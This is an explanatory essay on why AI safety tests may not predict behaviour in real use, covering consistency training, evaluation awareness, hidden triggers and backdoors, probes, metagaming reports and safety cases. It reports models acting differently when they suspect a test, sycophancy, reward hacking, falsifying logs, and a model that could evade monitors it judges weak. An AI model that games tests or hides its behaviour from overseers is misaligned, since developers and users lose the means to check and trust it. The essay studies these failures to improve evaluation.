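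Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, studied a narrower kind of transfer, to new prompt formats. They give a model the same question in several formats and train it towards the majority answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on five or ten formats and tested it on five others. On most of the four datasets, training on more formats improved both accuracy and agreement between the unseen formats, though one dataset showed a small decrease from five formats to ten. All the formats were ordinary templates for the same tasks, so the unseen ones may be new examples of a familiar kind. Hejabi and colleagues also scored answers by their probabilities, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise. They cite a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues that trained on paraphrases and tested on other changes, such as typing mistakes and translations. Accuracy was an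 average of 2.5% higher than with ordinary instruction training.

Transfer can also do harm. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to match two other sets of internal values: the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the activations of the small networks inside each layer that process tokens separately. On one held-out sycophancy test, averaged over five models, matching the attention weights left about 2% of the original effect, and matching the small networks' activations left 19%. Scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed.

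They then tested three versions of Gemma 3 27B, each trained to reduce one problem, on other problems. One problem was frustration, meaning replies that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

| Training | Sycophancy (untrained model = 1) | Harmful requests answered (%) | Frustration (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49 | 4.50 |
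| Sycophancy, small networks matched | 0.04 | 47 | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks, outputs matched | 0.42 | 51 | 0.81 |
| Frustration, outputs matched | 0.94 | 87 | 0.54 |

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Oddly, it did not reduce harmful answers on this test, so it is unclear what the model had learned. Training against frustration greatly increased harmful answers. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They expect transfer to help when two problems need the same correction and to do harm when they need opposite ones. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and three training runs.

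### When the consistent answer is wrong

Consistency training carries a model's behavior on clean prompts over to altered ones, including its mistakes. On one of Hejabi and colleagues' datasets, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised the agreement between the model's answers across prompt formats from 85% to 87%. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, was already very low and fell from 11 to 10.

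Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic questions in which the user always proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. A model could fit this data by checking the arithmetic or by simply agreeing with the user, and these behaviors differ only when the user is wrong. Depending on the method, consistency training then reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often increased it, but it usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored.

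Some of the methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score highest, the best of three answers is sycophantic 78% of the time. If they always score lowest, it is sycophantic only 6% of the time. In the experiments, however, much of the reduction in other kinds of misbehaviour came from training on the model's own answers, even without selection.

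Irpan and colleagues avoided this problem in their jailbreak training by using only requests that the model already refused when they were clean. Developers also have to decide which details of a prompt should not matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, such as a person's age or sex. An automated process, following a policy developed with experts, labels each pair according to whether those details affect what a correct answer must contain. If they don't, training equalises the model's average reward on the two prompts. The paper reports better invariance without a loss of quality. But equal rewards don't guarantee equal answers, because two different answers can get the same score.

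## Behaviour that depends on signs of being tested

Developers test a model to find out how it will behave in use. This works only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, which is itself an invariance. The change from testing to use is irrelevant because a tester and a customer who ask the same question should get the same answer.

This invariance is harder to check than the others. A tester can see whether a greeting matters by sending the same request with and without one, but can't send a request that isn't a test. Testers can copy the cues of real use that they know about into their tests, but any cues they have missed will still distinguish real use from testing.

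Suppose half the shoe company's customers write through a phone app that adds an order number to each request, and the developer's tests contain no order numbers. If the order number makes the model give the wrong deadline, half of its answers to customers will be wrong, no matter how many tests it has passed.

### Accidental and strategic dependence

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, describes simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the safe bridge. In deployment, the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent steers by the guardrails and falls in when they are missing. It depends on the guardrails by accident, like an image classifier that relies on the background.

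Another agent also aims to take as few steps as possible. It uses the safe bridge where there are many guardrails and a risky shortcut where there are few. Santos-Grueiro calls this strategic dependence, because the agent uses this cue to pursue different objectives in the two settings. In 100,000 simulated test runs, this agent failed 0.008% of the time, compared with 0.009% for an agent that always avoids lava. In use, it failed 48.4% of the time, compared with 0.024% for the lava-avoiding agent. The forum post *A Framework for Eval Awareness* uses the term "evaluation gaming" for cases where a model recognises a test and acts strategically to get a better outcome.

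Test results alone can't show whether a model's dependence on a cue is accidental or strategic, but the remedies differ. More varied training examples may well remove an accidental dependence on guardrails. If the dependence is strategic, the model may just switch to another cue when one is removed. Strategic failures are also more likely to occur where they do the most damage.

### What a perfect test record identifies

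Santos-Grueiro states this as a theorem. He calls a sequence of inputs and responses a history, and a test procedure can produce only a limited set of histories. A hypothesis about the model's alignment specifies how the model responds to every history, including those that no test produces. The model's responses may also depend on a signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. He calls a model evaluation-aware if its responses depend on such a signal, even if nothing in the model represents the idea of a test.

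The theorem has three assumptions:

- Testers see the model's behaviour on only finitely many histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
- Two different hypotheses agree on every history that the tests can produce and disagree on others.

Any set of test results is then equally likely under those two hypotheses, so no test of this kcan distinguish them. A perfect record only narrows the possibilities to hypotheses that predict the same test results, which may include both that the model is safe everywhere and that it is safe only when tested.

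Most of this restates the general argument that a finite set of cases doesn't determine how a model behaves on other inputs. The third assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, and the proof doesn't need the second. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs of hypotheses follow directly from the tests' limited coverage. He also accepts that severely restricting the possible models, for example to linear ones, could remove the problem.

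The assumption that a model is test-aware also limits statistical guarantees, which the general argument leaves intact. These guarantees hold only for the distribution that the tests came from, so if a cue separates testing from use, they no longer cover the requests that customers send.

Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. With the exact instructions used in training, it gave the right label for every new prompt. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label, and all but one of the rest contained the "evaluation" label. The model had mostly learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of being tested.

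He draws too strong a conclusion from the success of this training when he says that a preference for simple functions does not exclude test-dependent behaviour. The training data required the model to switch labels, so no function that ignored the cue could fit the data. A preference for simplicity matters when both kinds of function fit, and the experiment did not test that case.

### How realistic tests limit the difference

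A model can react only to differences that appear in its inputs. Santos-Grueiro uses this to prove a more encouraging result. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. This is zero if tests and real use look exactly alike, and at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if test and real inputs are equally common. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour. Then

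V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose a model making the best possible use of all the cues could correctly identify the setting 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the cues amount to a single yes/no signal of that accuracy, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points. A model that failed 0.1% of realistic tests could then fail at most 10.1% of the time in use. The permitted difference would fall to one percentage point only if the cues allowed a model to identify the setting correctly no more than 50.5% of the time.

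The result gives developers a good reason to make tests realistic, but it is hard to turn into a guarantee because it depends on the best possible way of telling tests from real use, which nobody knows. Even if a particular detector can't tell them apart, the model may be using a cue that the detector missed.

### Estimating failures in use from tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a hidden condition can mislead a tester. Suppose the condition holds for a share e of test inputs and a share d of inputs in use. A safe model ignores it. An unsafe model behaves identically except when the condition holds, and its average loss is then higher by L. The tester runs m independent random tests and estimates the model's average loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

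(dL/4)(1 − e)^m.

In the shoe example, let the condition be that the request contains an order number. Suppose order numbers appear in one test request in a million and in half of real requests, and the unsafe model gives the wrong deadline whenever one appears. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, then e = 10⁻⁶, d = 0.5 and L = 1. After 100,000 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The estimated failure rate is therefore off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the models.

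The safe model never fails, while the unsafe one fails half the time in use. With 90.5% probability, none of the 100,000 tests contains an order number, and the unsafe model passes every test, as the safe one does. The tester must then estimate the same failure rate for both, so its errors for the two models add up to at least 50 percentage points. A direct calculation gives a bound of about 23 points, which Srivastava's formula understates by about half.

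| Tests | Chance that no test contains an order number | Srivastava's bound, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 11.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 4.6 |
| 3,000,000 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006 |

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n formula would put the failure rate below 0.003%. That figure is correct for requests like the tests but badly wrong for customers' requests. If order numbers never occur in tests, e is zero and the bound stays at 12.5 points, however many tests the developer runs.

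The bound assumes that the tester sees no real requests. Ten real requests would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one with an order number, so a small sample of real use can be more useful than millions of tests.

### Testers who choose their inputs

The bound above is for a tester who draws random inputs from a fixed distribution. For an adaptive tester, who can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers, Srivastava proves only that the error can be at least

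(eL/4)(1 − me).

With the same e, L and m, this bound is about one in four million. It is small because the proof scatters the condition at random over all inputs, so on average the condition is as rare in use as in tests. A tester who always reported the safe model's loss would be off by only about one in a million on average. This bound is therefore no evidence that a model could pass adaptive tests and then fail often.

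Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a condition that is common in use but that testers cannot feasibly find. Each input contains two strings, and the unsafe behaviour appears when scrambling the second string gives the first. The scrambling function is infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The system's operator has the key and can make the strings match in every input. A tester without the key has a negligible chance of finding a match in any feasible number of tests.

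The proof also requires that the tester cannot run the scrambling function forwards. Otherwise, the tester could scramble any string to get a matching pair. A long random password in every real request would hide the behaviour from a black-box tester just as well, without any cryptographic assumption, but anyone who saw one real request would know the password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient black-box test can detect.

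These results apply most directly to sabotage, where someone deliberately builds a hidden condition into the model and controls the inputs that trigger it. Srivastava states that his bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such conditions.

### Does looking inside the model solve the problem?

Both Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava recommend looking at a model's internals. Two models that give the same answers under test may compute them differently, so their activations may differ. Researchers often look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) could recover evaluation awareness from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B.

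Srivastava calculates how many samples a developer would need to estimate the loss in use with a probe that detects the hidden condition. Let γ be the probe's accuracy when the condition holds plus its accuracy when it doesn't, minus 1. To bring the error below r with probability 1 − η, he requires

(18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

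This result depends mostly on having the real inputs. A developer who had them could run the model on 738 of them and count the wrong answers. A standard bound would then give the same precision without a probe. A probe could still be useful where people can't easily judge the answers, but Srivastava's method also needs the loss on each answer.

The method also assumes that the developer knows how accurate the probe is in use, which requires its accuracy on checked examples to carry over to unchecked requests. Suppose the hidden condition holds for half of real requests, and the probe detected it 90% of the time on the developer's examples but detects it only 30% of the time in use, while its false alarm rate stays at 10%. The probe then flags 20% of real requests, and Srivastava's correction turns this into an estimate of 12.5% instead of 50%. To discover the mistake, the developer would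 need real requests in which the condition is known to hold, and the tests don't include any.

The paper's proof also contains an error. Suppose the condition holds for 10% of real requests, the model fails on all of those and on no others, and the probe is right 90% of the time either way. The failure rate when the condition holds is then 100%, but the formula that should recover it gives 56%. A different correction might repair the result. This paper and Santos-Grueiro's are both single-author preprints, and their less elementary claims warrant some caution.

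Researchers with access to a model's internals can also change what it does in a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a language model that researchers trained to behave differently under evaluation, for instance by using type hints (a kind of annotation in computer code) only when tested. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations made it act during a test as it would in use. The researchers could check this because they had chosen both behaviours. Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary model behaves in use, so it is harder to tell whether the method has worked on one.

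A formal proof based on the model's weights would avoid these problems because it holds whether or not an input looks like a test. However, verifiers can't yet handle large language models.

### What models write about being tested

In September 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". They also found that its awareness of being tested affected how often it misbehaved.

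*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports how often such remarks appeared during o3's training. During a stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. The post uses "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring outside the scenario in the prompt, and this habit became more common on both kinds of test.

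In one experiment, researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its release. The model reasoned about the evaluation more as training went on. This increase did not occur when they told it that a score *below* the threshold would block its release. The difference fits a strategic response to being tested better than an accidental reaction to the wording of tests.

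Later training had mixed effects. In the test with the penalty for high scores, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of this ability training and o3's release, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. These decreases may mean that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which explanation was correct.

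In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations. The two figures come from different models, so they can't be compared with each other. Both are much lower than the rates in the alignment tests, but those tests were designed to give models a reason to misbehave.

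Other developers' models show similar behaviour. Li and colleagues report that Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of runs on some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo saw its highest rates yet in Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

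These figures count only what models write. When models answer without reasoning first, they mention evaluations less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them. The forum post also reports that a study of the internals of Claude Mythos found that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

### How well models can recognise tests

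Li and colleagues directly measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed them to 12 models and asked whether each came from a test. The researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

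The AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cutoff flags test transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than real ones. A model that acted on the same cues could therefore behave very differently in tests and in use.

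The choice of transcripts complicates the result. The test transcripts contained more chats and fewer coding tasks than the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test would score about 0.6. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble what a company's customers send. In one experiment, about 11% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts came from which model had written them. Every judge tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more real.

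The experiment also measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper bound on awareness, assuming that the questions bring out the models' full ability and that the models answer honestly. A model that hid its ability to recognise tests would score below its true ability.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a model's imperfect recognition of tests is less dangerous than it seems. Suppose a model has an independent 99% chance of recognising each test, and misbehaves whenever it fails to. It would have a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in 300 tests. But a more cautious model could misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it. The share of tests that produce this certainty (Srivastava's e) and the share of real requests that do (Srivastava's d) then become the important quantities.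 A model that misses many tests could therefore still be hard to catch if it is rarely this certain during a test.

### Can confidence fall short of proof?

Some writers argue that testing can't cover the most important change in conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must train a dangerous system under safe conditions and then rely on its behaviour under dangerous ones. He says they can't test it under dangerous conditions first, because a failure there could kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar problem in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He writes that a model has to generalise correctly from situations where misbehaviour would do little harm to situations where it could seize power, with no room for mistakes.

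This problem remains even if developers remove every superficial sign of a test. A model that can really copy itself to an outside computer is in a different situation from one in a convincing simulation. A capable model might be able to detect the difference, for example by looking for information that the simulation's designers could not have invented. Developers can't remove that difference without making the test as dangerous as the real situation.

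If the argument is right, the shift can't be completely covered in advance, but good behaviour in safe situations could still be evidence about behaviour in dangerous ones. Carlsmith thinks developers might become justifiably confident if they could rule out that a model is faking good behaviour, and then study closely how its training generalises. The consistency-training studies measured generalisation between safe situations by testing kinds of bias that were not in the training data. Their results were uneven, so they support only modest confidence about the much larger change to dangerous situations.

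More realistic tests also help. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests resemble real use, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested. Developers can make a test more realistic by taking a real conversation with an earlier model, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the earlier model's style still affected how real such transcripts looked, even when they replaced the last nine messages. Training models to ignore known signs of a test may also help, but the effect may not carry over to signs that the developers have missed.

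Staged release avoids the need to imitate real use because the first users are real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that staged release finds failures that testing misses, though these failures may not have involved any awareness of being tested. Staged release works less well for failures that depend on scale, or for a model that behaves well until it has more access. It also relies on the early failures being small enough to recover from.

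The disagreement therefore depends partly on what could go wrong. For the shoe company, a wrong deadline costs some money and a customer will soon complain, so realistic tests and a gradual release are probably enough. If a single failure could be irreversible, evidence from recoverable failures is much less reassuring, especially when the model may be able to tell which situation it is in.

### Safety cases in 2026

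A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. A safety case can combine test results with evidence from a model's design, training and monitoring, so it doesn't have to rely only on how the model behaves when tested.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines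 ask developers to:

- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring;
- try repeatedly to break out of the closed environments in which models train;
- keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter;
- monitor runs live, and pause them automatically before a misaligned action does harm.

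The guidelines cover training but not later use. Li and colleagues say that any safety case built on an easily recognised test has to allow for the model behaving differently in deployment. They recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A high score would show that the test is weak evidence, but a low score would not prove that a model can't recognise it.

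OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The company uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. It monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

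Layers of safeguards add the most protection if they fail independently, as with the programs that vote in safety-critical software. A model that behaved well only when it expected to be watched could pass the alignment tests and also evade monitoring whenever it correctly judged that the monitor would miss something. A safety case that multiplied the failure rates of the tests and the monitor would then greatly understate the risk.
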